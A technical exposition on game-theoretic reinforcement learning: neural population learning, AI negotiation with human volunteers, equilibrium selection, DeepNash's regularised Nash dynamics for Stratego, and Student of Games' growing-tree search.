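Liu and colleagues tested this on running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around a grid collecting the three items and see only the area in front of them. The first three policies each specialised in one item. The fourth watched what its opponent collected and countered it, and the fifth learned to deceive the fourth. To see whether sharing a network helped, the researchers trained new agents against fixed mixtures of these policies. An agent starting from scratch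 slowly learned a good response to a mixture of the first two. It failed against mixtures of the first four or seven, even after long training, while agents that began with NeuPL's perception and memory layers succeeded. A NeuPL population of eight also beat PSRO populations of eight, including some trained for twice as many steps.

The original method was limited to symmetric zero-sum games, as was a successor, *Simplex Neural Population Learning* (2022), which trained the network to respond well to any mixture of its policies. Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper combined NeuPL with JPSRO to cover games with several players and mixed interests, which exposed a flaw. Suppose one player publicly picks left, middle or right, and the other earns a point for picking something else. If the first player always picks left, the second learns only how to respond to left. Because the policies share a network,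 training another policy can change how the second player responds to middle or right, so later policies learn against an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing.

The combined algorithm, NeuPL-JPSRO, therefore freezes a copy of the network at the start of each round and trains new policies against it. It then trains the shared network to reproduce the new policies, with a penalty for changing how older policies behave. If this copying were exact, the algorithm would be equivalent to JPSRO and would provably converge to a coarse correlated equilibrium. With real networks the copying is approximate, so convergence has to be tested by experiment. In six OpenSpiel games, NeuPL-JPSRO converged about as fast as JPSRO with exact best responses, and in some of them it held up to 64 policies per player.

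Liu and colleagues also had two players control a simulated cheetah, one moving the front legs and the other the back legs, with a shared reward for running forward. In early rounds the back-leg player learned to lift its unskilled partner out of the way. Later the two learned to run together, and after 16 rounds they outperformed pairs trained by self-play. A version of the back-leg policy trained for partners of uncertain ability tested its partner during the run and took over if the partner was no help.

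In four-player capture-the-flag, nobody can compute the distance to equilibrium, so the researchers trained new agents to exploit the population. From the sixth round on, even the best of six attempts failed, and the researchers concluded that the population was close to equilibrium. But after three rounds, agents trained from scratch could no longer find weaknesses, while agents with a head start from NeuPL's layers still could. A failed attempt may therefore reflect the new agent's limits more than the population's closeness to equilibrium.

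### Negotiating with people

Unlike the experiments above, *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) involved people. The researchers trained agents without any human data and then had them negotiate with paid volunteers. In the game, Deal or No Deal, two players divide five to seven books, hats and basketballs. Each has private values for the items, and the whole pool is always worth 10 to each player. They take turns making proposals, and if they haven't agreed after ten turns, both get nothing.

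The researchers drew on the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over having no deal, and so favours deals that are both efficient and balanced. Suppose the pool is two books, two hats and a ball. Ann values a book at 1, a hat at 3 and the ball at 2, while Ben values them at 4, 0 and 2. If Ann takes the hats and the ball and Ben takes the books, both get 8 and the product is 64. If Ben gets the ball as well, Ann gets 6 and Ben gets 10, so the total is still 16 but the product drops to 60.

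The agents came from PSRO with a stronger best response, based on the kind of tree search used in AlphaZero. Searching a game with hidden information requires guessing what the opponent holds, and this game has more than ten trillion information states for the first player alone. Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained a generative network to propose likely values for the opponent from what the agent has seen so far. For each simulated continuation, the program draws one of these guesses, uses Bayes' rule to choose a likely opponent policy from the PSRO population, and plays on from there. With enough training data, the learned guesses worked about as well as the exact probabilities. Against a strong opponent, an agent without search still did worse after 20,000 games.

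They trained more than 100 agents and selected five by their results against each other. In total, 129 people played 547 games against these agents for real money:

| Agent | Human's average | Agent's average | Combined average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without search | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 38.1 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 28.1 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 33.1 |
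| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 41.4 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 44.2 |

When people negotiated with each other, they averaged 6.93, for a product of about 48. The fair agent came closest, with a combined average within the margin of error of the human figure. People scored higher against it than against other people, but the agent scored lower than they did. The agents chosen for competing well against other programs did worst against people, even when only the agents' own scores are counted.

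The bargaining solution plays a narrower part in this than the title suggests. It did well as a meta-solver in a separate game of trading coloured chips, where it brought three players closer to outcomes that nobody could improve without hurting someone else. But none of the five agents that faced people had trained with it as the meta-solver. The cooperative and fair agents used the product only to value outcomes in their search. Li, Lanctot and colleagues suggest that the fair agent may have adapted well to its partners because it valued outcomes by the product or because its meta-solver gave weight to many different policies. The product is the likelier reason, since the two competitive agents also trained with maximum Gini meta-solvers. Still, somebody who sent an agent to bargain for them might prefer the self-play agent, with its score of 6.50, to the fair one.

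### Equilibrium selection

Game theorists call the choice among several equilibria the equilibrium selection problem. The equilibria of Chicken show how much can depend on it:

| Equilibrium | Both swerve | One goes straight | Crash | Average per driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same driver always goes straight | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.50 (7 and 2) |
| Drivers randomise independently | 44% | 44% | 11% | 4.67 |
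| Shared coin decides who goes straight | 0% | 100% | 0% | 4.50 |
| Most evenly spread (maximum Gini) | 26% | 59% | 15% | 4.24 |
| Highest total payoff | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5.25 |

No driver would gain by deviating from any of these equilibria, so a measure such as NashConv or its correlated counterpart doesn't distinguish the good ones from the bad. The maximum Gini rule selects a unique equilibrium, but here it is the worst one for the drivers as a pair, because spreading the probability evenly gives crashes some probability. Marris and colleagues also describe a stricter variant that picks the equilibrium in which a player loses the most by disobeying, which in Chicken is the shared coin.

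Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff doesn't always give a unique answer, and the answer depends on the units. Multiplying one player's payoffs by ten doesn't affect that player's decisions, yet it can change which equilibrium has the highest total. The Gini rule and the Nash bargaining solution don't depend on the units. The designer still has to decide whether to care about the total, the balance between players or the risk of a crash.

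The choice also affects training, because each new policy learns to respond to the equilibrium the meta-solver picked. Bighashdel and colleagues warn that PSRO can overfit to one equilibrium of a general-sum game and leave the rest of the strategy space unexplored. In *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2025) used subgame perfect equilibria as training targets. These equilibria rule out threats that a player would not carry out. In their tests, which included a bargaining game, PSRO converged faster with these than with ordinary Nash equilibria.

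Researchers are still working on the problem. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) aims to steer learning agents towards correlated equilibria in which no player could do better without making another worse off. But a selection rule helps the two drivers on the narrow road only if both use it. Marris and colleagues similarly note that players with a correlating device still need some way to agree on the distribution it draws from.

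## How did DeepNash learn to play Stratego without search?

DeepNash, the Stratego program that DeepMind introduced in 2022, learned by playing billions of games against itself. It picks each move with a neural network instead of looking ahead through possible continuations. Stratego is difficult because of its size, not because of the choice between equilibria from the last section, which doesn't arise in a two-player zero-sum game.

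### The rules and size of Stratego

Two players play Stratego on a 10-by-10 board with two lakes in the middle that no piece can enter. Before the first move, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the four nearest rows. The players then take turns moving one piece, normally one square forwards, backwards or sideways. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked piece leaves the board. If the ranks are equal, both leave. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag or leaving them with no legal move.

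| Piece | Rank | Number per side | Special rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshal | 10 | 1 | loses if the Spy attacks it |
| General | 9 | 1 | |
| Colonel | 8 | 2 | |
| Major | 7 | 3 | |
| Captain | 6 | 4 | |
| Lieutenant | 5 | 4 | |
| Sergeant | 4 | 4 | |
| Miner | 3 | 5 | captures Bombs |
| Scout | 2 | 8 | moves any distance in a straight line |
| Spy | lowest | 1 | beats the Marshal, but only when attacking |
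| Bomb | none | 6 | cannot move; beats every attacker except a Miner |
| Flag | none | 1 | cannot move |

Competitive play also has rules against stalling. A piece may not shuttle between the same two squares indefinitely, and a player may not chase an enemy piece forever. A program therefore needs a record of recent moves as well as the current position.

Perolat and colleagues put the game tree at about $10^{535}$ nodes, which is $10^{175}$ times the size of the tree for Go. They also give the number of possible deployments as $10^{66}$ for each player, but that figure fits the two players together. Pieces of the same type are interchangeable, so one side has

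$$\frac{40!}{8!\,6!\,5!\,(4!)^3\,3!\,2!} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{33}$$

different deployments. The square of this number, about $2 \times 10^{66}$, counts the starting positions of the whole board.

### Why the search methods from poker did not fit

The strongest poker programs search during play. Because the opponent's cards are hidden, they search from what both players can see, such as the betting so far, rather than from the true position. They also track the probability that each player holds each possible hand. The search then works out a policy for every possible hand, including those the program doesn't hold, because the value of a bet depends on which other hands the player would also have bet with.

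In Texas hold'em a player has one of 1,326 possible hands, so a list of them is short. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A Stratego program using them would need a list with more than $10^{33}$ entries at the start of the game. The list gets shorter as battles reveal pieces, but players keep their most important pieces hidden for as long as they can.

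The length of the game is another obstacle. A poker hand ends after a few decisions, whereas a Stratego game often takes hundreds of moves, most of which have no obvious effect on who wins. DeepMind's account, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022), adds that modelling the opponent's pieces early in the game would be ineffective, if not impossible, because the program has so little information about them.

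DeepNash does not search during play, so it has to learn its whole strategy in training. Naive self-play cycles through strategies instead of converging, and averaging the policies of many neural networks is awkward. The learning algorithm therefore had to produce a final network that played well on its own.

### Regularised Nash dynamics in three steps

DeepNash's training algorithm, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), changes the game so that self-play converges, then corrects for the change. It starts with any reference policy $\pi_{\text{reg}}$ that gives every action a nonzero probability, then repeats three steps.

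**1. Transform the rewards.** Each player pays a penalty for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and the opponent receives whatever the player pays. If $r^i$ is player $i$'s original reward, the new one is

$$\tilde r^i = r^i - \eta \log\frac{\pi^i(a^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{reg}}(a^i)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi^{-i}(a^{-i})}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{reg}}(a^{-i})}.$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $-i$ is the opponent. If the player chooses an action less often than the reference does, the logarithm is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. The changes to the two players' rewards cancel, which keeps the game zero-sum.

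**2. The players learn until their policies stop changing.** Both follow the replicator dynamics with the transformed rewards until they reach this fixed point.

**3. Update the reference.** The fixed point becomes the new reference policy, and the algorithm returns to step 1.

The fixed point has a simple form. The replicator dynamics stop only when all of a player's actions earn the same. Let $Q(a)$ be the action's payoff in the original game against the opponent's fixed-point policy. The opponent's penalty does not depend on the player's action, so $Q(a) - \eta \log(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{reg}}(a))$ must be equal for every action $a$. Rearranging gives

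$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_{\text{reg}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\eta}.$$

The new policy is thus the old reference policy, with probability shifted towards the actions that earn more reward. A larger $\eta$ keeps the new policy closer to the reference.

### A run on matching pennies

In the DeepNash paper, Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Both players start with a reference policy that shows heads with probability 0.999, and $\eta$ is 0.2. At the first fixed point, the row player, who wants the coins to match, shows heads with probability 0.896, and the column player shows heads with probability 0.263.

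We can check the row player's figure with the formula. Against a column player who shows heads 26.3% of the time, playing heads earns the row player 2 × 0.263 − 1 = −0.474, and playing tails earns +0.474. Dividing by 0.2 gives −2.37 and +2.37. Heads gets a weight of $0.999 \times e^{-2.37} \approx 0.093$, and tails gets $0.001 \times e^{2.37} \approx 0.011$. The row player's probability of playing heads is 0.093 / 0.104, or about 0.90.

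The row player still shows heads most of the time even though tails would now earn more, because the penalty for leaving the reference cancels the gain. This policy is a poor one in the original game. But it becomes the reference for the second round, and solving the same pair of equations again gives about 0.47 and 0.39. Two more rounds bring both players close to one half:

| Reference after | Row shows heads | Column shows heads | Exploitability |
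|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| round 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| round 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| round 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| round 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | under 0.01 |

Choosing $\eta$ involves a trade-off. With $\eta = 1$ and the same start, the first fixed point is 0.9999 and 0.993, so a whole round of learning barely changes anything. With a very small $\eta$, the first fixed point would be close to the equilibrium, but the players would take a long time to settle because their game would be almost the original one, in which they circle forever.

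### Why it converges

The theory comes from the 2020 paper in which Perolat and colleagues extended the recurrence results to sequential games. In the original game, if an equilibrium uses every action, the learners circle it at a constant distance (by a suitable measure). The penalty adds a term that always pulls them towards the equilibrium of the transformed game. For the replicator dynamics in matrix games, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\eta t}$, where $t$ is time. The guaranteed rate for this version of the penalty is slower in sequential games, because the players rarely visit some information states and so learn little about them.

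The outer loop has its own guarantee. If $\pi^*$ is an equilibrium of the original matrix game and $\pi_k$ the reference after $k$ rounds, then, adding up the divergences of both players,

$$\text{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_k) \le \text{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_{k-1}) - \text{KL}(\pi_k, \pi_{k-1}).$$

Every round that changes the reference therefore brings it closer to the equilibrium.

For sequential games, the 2020 paper proves convergence only when every equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, and conjectures that this restriction is unnecessary. The restriction excludes even Kuhn poker, where a player with the jack should always fold to a bet. All of these proofs also assume exact payoffs, continuous-time learning and a fixed point that the players reach, and none of these conditions holds for a neural network trained on sampled games.

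Early small-scale experiments were encouraging. In Leduc poker, a neural version that gradually reduced $\eta$ from 1 to 0.05 reached a NashConv of 0.10. Neural fictitious self-play had reached 0.12, and none of the OpenSpiel algorithms in the comparison had got below 0.2. Training sometimes diverged when $\eta$ fell too low. Updating the reference policy instead let the researchers keep $\eta$ high, which made the method less sensitive to this setting.

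The third step distinguishes R-NaD from methods that pull towards a fixed reference policy. *NashDreamer* (2026), which uses R-NaD to train agents with a learned model of the game, compares R-NaD with one such method, magnetic mirror descent. With a fixed reference and a constant penalty, magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to converge only to a compromise between the reference and the equilibrium, so some exploitability remains. In matching pennies, this would be like stopping after the first round.

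R-NaD's convergence guarantee does not generally extend to games with more than two players. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) adapted OpenSpiel's implementation to Liar's Poker, a bluffing game for several players. If each opponent receives the full amount of a player's penalty, the rewards no longer add up to zero, so one of the paper's two versions divides that amount equally among the opponents. The convergence proof still does not apply, because it requires two players with opposed interests or a similarly restrictive structure.

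### Neural replicator dynamics

The replicator equation changes a table of probabilities directly. Stratego has far too many information states for a table, so DeepNash needed a version for neural networks. DeepMind researchers already had one, called neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD). *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a one-line change to the ordinary policy gradient.

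A policy network normally gives each action a score $y(a)$, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{y(a)}$. Let $q(a)$ be the estimated payoff of an action, $v$ the average payoff of the current policy and $s$ the size of the learning step. If the program keeps a separate score for each action and considers all the actions at once, the two methods change the scores as follows:

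$$\text{policy gradient:}\quad \Delta y(a) = s\,\pi(a)\,[q(a) - v]$$

$$\text{NeuRD:}\quad \Delta y(a) = s\,[q(a) - v]$$

The only difference is the factor $\pi(a)$. Suppose an action with a probability of 0.01 becomes better than average by 1. With a step size of 0.1, the policy gradient raises its score by 0.001, and NeuRD raises it by 0.1. The policy gradient is therefore slow to bring back an action whose probability is near zero. This causes little trouble in a fixed environment, but in a game an action can become good again whenever the opponent changes strategy.

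Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with matching pennies against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They gave the learner a third option, forfeiting the round, which is never worth choosing. With this option available, the policy gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, even with a well-chosen step size. The regret of multiplicative weights, which is the same algorithm as NeuRD in a game this simple, stayed constant.

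They then trained networks on three small games, Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Goofspiel, and deliberately made the rewards unstable by reversing the sign of all the payoffs twice during training. Over 40 random starting networks, NeuRD converged faster than a plain policy gradient in all three games and ended with a lower NashConv. In the large 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, R-NaD compared less favourably with well-tuned modern methods.

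Without the factor $\pi(a)$, nothing slows NeuRD's scores down, so they can drift towards plus or minus infinity. The program therefore ignores any change that would push a score beyond a chosen limit.

### The network and what it sees

DeepNash's network has a shared body that processes the board much as an image-recognition network processes a picture. The result goes to four smaller parts, called heads. One places the pieces before the game, one picks the piece to move, one picks its destination, and one estimates who will win. Moves are split into two choices so the network doesn't have to score every combination of piece and destination at once.

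DeepNash's input is a stack of 82 grids, each the size of the board. They show its own pieces, the public information about both sides' pieces and the last 40 moves. The public information includes which types each hidden piece could still be. For example, a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag. DeepNash also gets this information about its own pieces, so it can see what the opponent could have worked out about them. Bluffing would be hard to learn without this, since a Scout can pass for a Marshal only until something gives it away.

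The network never receives the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces, and DeepNash has no separate component that guesses them, which is why Perolat and colleagues call the method model-free. The network may learn to do something equivalent to guessing, but it isn't explicitly trained to.

### Learning from billions of games

During training, copies of the network play complete games against each other, and a learner uses the results to adjust the network. To work out which of several hundred moves contributed to a win, the learner uses the value head, which estimates the outcome from each position. A move gets a higher value if the estimate improves after it than if the estimate gets worse.

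The network has usually changed a little between playing a game and training on it. A method called v-trace corrects for this by giving more weight to moves that the current network would choose more often than the older one did, up to a limit that keeps rare moves from dominating the estimate. Perolat and colleagues adapted v-trace to two-player games with hidden information. The NeuRD update then uses the estimated values, which include the R-NaD penalty.

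In practice, DeepNash trains for a set number of steps rather than until it reaches an exact fixed point, then makes a recent version of the network the new reference. It blends the old reference into the new one gradually, because a sudden switch would disrupt the players' rewards.

A trained network still gives a little probability to bad moves, which matters more in a long game. If a player has a 0.1% chance of blundering on each turn, it has about an 18% chance of blundering at least once in 200 turns. Towards the end of training, a fine-tuning phase therefore sets the smallest probabilities to zero and rounds the others. DeepNash also filters out unlikely moves when it plays real opponents. It still chooses randomly among the remaining moves, which keeps it unpredictable. The theory of R-NaD does not cover these practical additions.

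Training took 7.21 million learning steps with 768 games in each, or about 5.5 billion games. It ran on 1,024 nodes of Google's own AI processors, some for playing and some for learning. Sokota and colleagues estimated that the computation cost millions of dollars. A university lab could hardly have repeated the run once, let alone several times to see how much the result depended on luck.

### Matches against programs and people

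Perolat and colleagues first tested DeepNash against eight Stratego programs, including several winners of the Computer Stratego World Championship. DeepNash had not played against any of them in training.

| Opponent | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 30 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Master of the Flag | 30 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Demon of Ignorance | 800 | 97.1% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
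| Asmodeus | 800 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Celsius | 800 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Celsius 1.1 | 800 | 97.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| PeternLewis | 800 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Vixen | 800 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DeepNash won more than 97% of its games against each of the Stratego programs it played. Those programs had struggled to get beyond amateur level, so beating them is only weak evidence of how well DeepNash plays against experts.

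The harder test was in April 2022, when DeepNash played 50 ranked games against experts on Gravon, an online platform with many of the strongest Stratego players. It won 42, or 84%, which put it third in both Gravon's 2022 ranking and its all-time ranking, which goes back to 2002. Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, said that DeepNash's level of play surprised him and that he expected it to do very well at the human world championships.

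Fifty games is a small sample. If the games were independent, the result would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 71% to 92%. The opponents also varied in strength, and none played a long series against DeepNash. A fixed policy can do well against people who play it a few times and still have a flaw that an opponent could find over many games.

DeepMind overstated DeepNash's results when it announced that Stratego had been "mastered". DeepNash ranked third, behind two people. Sokota and colleagues, who built the later Stratego program Ataraxos, say that DeepNash did not reach the level of the top humans, and that human players remained superior until Ataraxos beat the most decorated player in the game's history.

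### What the bluffs show

DeepNash deploys its pieces much like strong human players do. It nearly always puts the Flag on the back row, often with Bombs around it. Occasionally it leaves the Flag without Bombs, which keeps opponents from assuming that a cluster of unmoved pieces must hide the Flag.

Perolat and colleagues also describe several moments from games against people:

- DeepNash used an unrevealed Scout, one of the weakest pieces, to chase the opponent's Colonel. A piece that dares to chase a Colonel should be a General or a Marshal, and DeepNash had already lost its General. The opponent apparently concluded that it was the Marshal and tried to ambush it with the Spy. Since the Spy beats nothing that fights back except the Marshal, it was lost to a Scout.
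- In another position, DeepNash moved an unrevealed Scout up to the opponent's Marshal, as if it were the Spy. The threat restricted what the opponent could safely do, and DeepNash won a Lieutenant a few moves later.
- In a third game, DeepNash gave up a Major and a Colonel early on, among other pieces, while its opponent kept every piece ranked 7 or higher. In exchange, it had located the enemy Marshal and General, a Colonel and two Majors. The value head put its chance of winning at 70% despite the lost material, and it did win.

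DeepNash learned these tactics from training that rewarded only the result of the game, apart from the R-NaD penalty. Nobody programmed them or gave it examples of people using them. Equilibrium play includes some bluffing, as in Kuhn poker, so game theory predicts that a method that reduces exploitability will learn to bluff.

DeepNash's bluffs don't show that it understands what its opponents believe. It could have chased with the Scout because it had learned to estimate the opponent's beliefs, or because such chases had often worked in training. The moves would look the same either way, and the researchers supplied the explanation in terms of what the human thought. A few striking games also can't show whether DeepNash bluffs as often as an equilibrium strategy would. Both players in Stratego agree to conceal and mislead, so bluffing in the game is not evidence that a system would deceive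 people who expect honesty.

### How close is DeepNash to an equilibrium?

DeepMind's announcement says that DeepNash's style of play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit. But the researchers never measured how close DeepNash came to one, because they could not calculate exploitability exactly in a game as large as full Stratego. The claim rests on the theory for exact learning, experiments in small games, and the match results.

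Perolat and colleagues could have partly tested DeepNash's exploitability by training a new agent to beat it, but they report no such attempt. *NashPG* (2025), which uses R-NaD as a baseline for a new algorithm, runs this kind of test in three games, including Battleship and two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It freezes the finished policy and trains a new agent for 10,000 steps to beat it. The new agent's average winnings are a lower bound on what a perfect opponent could win. In four other games, with up to 27 million information states, the paper computes exploitability exactly.

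Search could also have corrected some of the network's mistakes during play, though it is not guaranteed to help. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses R-NaD with NeuRD to train a policy further on the part of the game that remains. In matching pennies with uneven payoffs and in rock-paper-scissors, the researchers started from policies with an exploitability below 0.02. When they used a method designed to stop the opponent from taking advantage of the change in policy, exploitability first rose, then settled slightly above where it had started. Search has little room to improve a policy that is already very near equilibrium and much more room to make it worse, but nobody measured whether DeepNash was that close.

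## How does Student of Games play both chess and poker?

DeepNash doesn't use search because Stratego has too much hidden information for the search methods used in poker. Search still helps in games with less hidden information. *Student of Games* (Schmid and colleagues, 2021) describes a single algorithm, built by another DeepMind team, that uses search to play chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard. It trains a separate neural network for each game but learns and searches the same way in all four. The system was first called Player of Games, the name used in Synced's *DeepMind's PoG Excels in Perfect and Imperfect Information Games* (2021), and Schmid and colleagues published the final version of the paper in *Science Advances* in 2023.

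### Why a poker position has no single value

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program for chess, Go and shogi, searches some moves ahead and then uses a neural network to estimate who is winning. This works because each position in these games has one value, which doesn't depend on how the players got there or what they believe.

Poker positions have no such value. In Kuhn poker, suppose the first player bets and the second player holds the queen, so the first player must have the jack or the king. Calling wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king, while folding loses 1. If a share $b$ of these bets are bluffs with the jack, calling earns $4b - 2$ on average. If the first player never bluffs, the second player should fold, and the position is worth −1. If half the bets are bluffs, the second player should call, and it is worth 0. The position's value therefore depends on how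 often the first player bluffs, even when the second player's card and the chips on the table are the same.

Using the values from equilibrium play doesn't help. At equilibrium, a first player with the jack loses 1 on average whether they bet or pass. A program that searched one move ahead with these fixed values would rate the two actions equally and might bet every time. If it also always bet the king, half the bets faced by an opponent with the queen would be bluffs. The opponent would start calling, and betting the jack would lose 2 every time. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the poker program Libratus, say that the value of an action depends on the probability with which it is played.

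### Public states and beliefs

Student of Games solves this problem as the poker programs in the last section do, by searching from a public belief state. This combines what all the players have seen, called the public state, with a probability for each information state that each player could be in.

Garrido-Merchán calculates the probabilities of the first player's possible cards in Kuhn poker. Suppose the first player always passes with the jack or the queen and passes two thirds of the time with the king. After a pass, the three cards have relative weights of 1, 1 and 2/3, so by Bayes' rule their probabilities are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. A network couldn't estimate a definite value from the word "pass" alone, because there isn't one. Giving it the actual card would let it use information the opponent can't act on.

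*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a thought experiment to explain why beliefs are enough. Two players each get one of 52 cards, which only a referee can see. On each turn, a player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with every possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card they actually hold. Both players can update their beliefs about the cards after each action, and neither knows anything the other doesn't. This makes it a game of full information, like chess, but it is strategically identical to the original game, in which players see their own cards.

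In a two-player zero-sum game, each public belief state therefore has a single value if both sides play an equilibrium from there on. But a move in the referee's game is a list of 156 probabilities, three for each card, so a program can't try the moves one by one as it would in chess. It needs CFR or a similar algorithm to adjust all the probabilities together.

### The poker programs that came first

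Poker researchers had most of these pieces by 2017. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) combined CFR, a limited look-ahead and a network that valued hands given both players' beliefs. The program beat 33 professionals over 44,852 hands, winning an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand. A big blind is the larger forced bet that starts each hand, and professionals consider a margin of 0.05 sizable. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, solved a simplified version of the whole game in advance, worked out finer details during play, and filled in gaps that its opponents' bets had revealed. It beat four top specialists over 120,000 hands. Both programs depended on preparation specific to poker. DeepStack's network learned from millions of randomly generated poker situations. ReBeL, which Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook introduced in 2020, learned from situations in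 its own games instead. When they trained a network on random beliefs, it learned nothing useful.

### Growing-tree CFR

DeepStack and ReBeL search to a fixed depth. This works in poker, where betting rounds are short, but chess and Go have too many continuations to examine them all equally. Student of Games starts with a small tree of public states and expands it as it searches. This method, called growing-tree CFR, alternates between two phases.

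1. In the regret update phase, the program runs CFR on the current tree. Wherever the tree stops before the end of the game, the network supplies the values.
2. In the expansion phase, the program simulates play from the root. It draws the hidden information from the current beliefs, then follows a path down the tree. Half of the weight in choosing each move comes from the CFR policy and half from a rule like AlphaZero's, which favours promising moves that the search has rarely tried. When the path leaves the tree, the program adds a new public state there.

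In chess and Go, the program adds only the most promising child at each expansion, so it can search a few good lines deeply. Each player has only one information state at each position, so the beliefs are trivial and CFR has just one policy to improve.

The network takes a public belief state as input and returns a counterfactual value for every information state of both players, along with a suggested policy for the player to move. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible hands per player, so the network returns 2,652 values for each leaf of the tree. Because the beliefs at a leaf change whenever CFR changes the policies above it, the program has to run the network again in each CFR iteration.

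Matching pennies with the paper face down shows why this works. Suppose the search covers only the first player's choice, the network values what comes next, and the current policy writes heads 60% of the time. An opponent who knows this will show tails, so an accurate network returns −1 for heads and +1 for tails. The current policy averages −0.2, so the regrets are −0.8 for heads and +1.2 for tails, and regret matching switches to writing tails every time. The beliefs now favor tails, so the network returns +1 for heads and −1 for tails. This adds 2 to the regret for heads and nothing to the regret for tails. Both totals are now 1.2, so the next policy is half and half. With fixed values of 0 for both choices, the search would have had no reason to move away from 60%.

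### Searching again on every turn

A program that searches afresh on each turn has to work out what the opponent might be holding. It can calculate this from both players' policies during self-play, but a real opponent's policy is unknown.

A program that simply assumes its opponent has been playing as its search predicted can be easy to exploit. Suppose the program is the second player in matching pennies, and its search predicts that the first player writes heads 50.01% of the time. The best reply is to show tails every time, but an opponent who expected this would write tails and always win. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues call this kind of search unsafe and make the same point with a version of rock-paper-scissors.

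Student of Games uses DeepStack's remedy, continual re-solving. Between turns, the program stores two lists: the probability of each hand it could hold, given how it has played, and the value its last search gave to each hand the opponent could hold. The new search begins by letting the opponent choose, for each hand, whether to take the stored value and leave or to play on. If a new policy gave some hand more than its stored value, the opponent would gain by playing on with it, so CFR corrects the policy.

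In the example, the remembered values are 0 for heads and 0 for tails. If the program always showed tails, an opponent who had written tails would play on and win 1. Without estimating how often the opponent writes heads, the search finds an even mixture of heads and tails, because only that mixture holds both of the opponent's choices to 0.

### Training on its own games

Training also relies on search. The program plays against itself, searching before every move, and the network learns to predict the policy that each search produces. The program also saves some of the public belief states that the network evaluated during the search. Separate processes then solve these with their own searches, and the network learns to predict the resulting values.

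Those extra searches also use the network, and they add some of their own leaves to the queue. Early in training, the targets are poor because the network is. Values near the end of the game become accurate first, because the search can reach real results there, and the improvement then spreads back to earlier positions.

### What the theorem guarantees

For DeepStack, Moravčík and colleagues proved that the exploitability of the resulting strategy is less than

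$$k_1 \varepsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the network's values, $T$ is the number of CFR rounds in each search, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. Four times as many rounds halve the second term, but no amount of search removes the first. Schmid and colleagues proved a bound with the same two sources of error for trees that grow during the search. It requires that the program never remove a public state once it is in the tree.

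AlphaZero's search has no comparable guarantee in games with hidden information. But the experiments with Student of Games didn't meet all of the theorem's conditions. The bound for a finite number of rounds holds only if each expansion adds all the children of a public state, so it doesn't cover the chess and Go programs, which add only one. In poker the program considers only a few bet sizes, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that their own theorem doesn't hold with the same shortcut. Nobody can measure $\varepsilon$ in a large game either. The theorem gives good reason to expect that more computation and a better network will help, but it gives no useful bound on how exploitable the trained programs are.

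### Results in four games

| Game | Student of Games | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of 420 | AlphaZero: 592 |
| Go | Elo rating of 1,970 | AlphaZero: 3,139 |
| Heads-up no-limit hold'em, against Slumbot | won 7 ± 3 milli-big-blinds per hand | ReBeL: 45 ± 5; Supremus: 176 ± 44 |
| Scotland Yard, against PimBot | won 55% of games | |

The zero point of each Elo scale is arbitrary, so only the gaps matter. In chess, Student of Games was 172 points behind AlphaZero, so it should score about 27% in games between the two. Student of Games was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program, when Stockfish had four processor threads and one second per move. In Go, it was 1,169 points behind AlphaZero and won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero's strongest version. It was still more than 1,100 points ahead of Pachi, an older Go program, and Schmid and colleagues put it at the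 level of a top amateur or possibly a professional.

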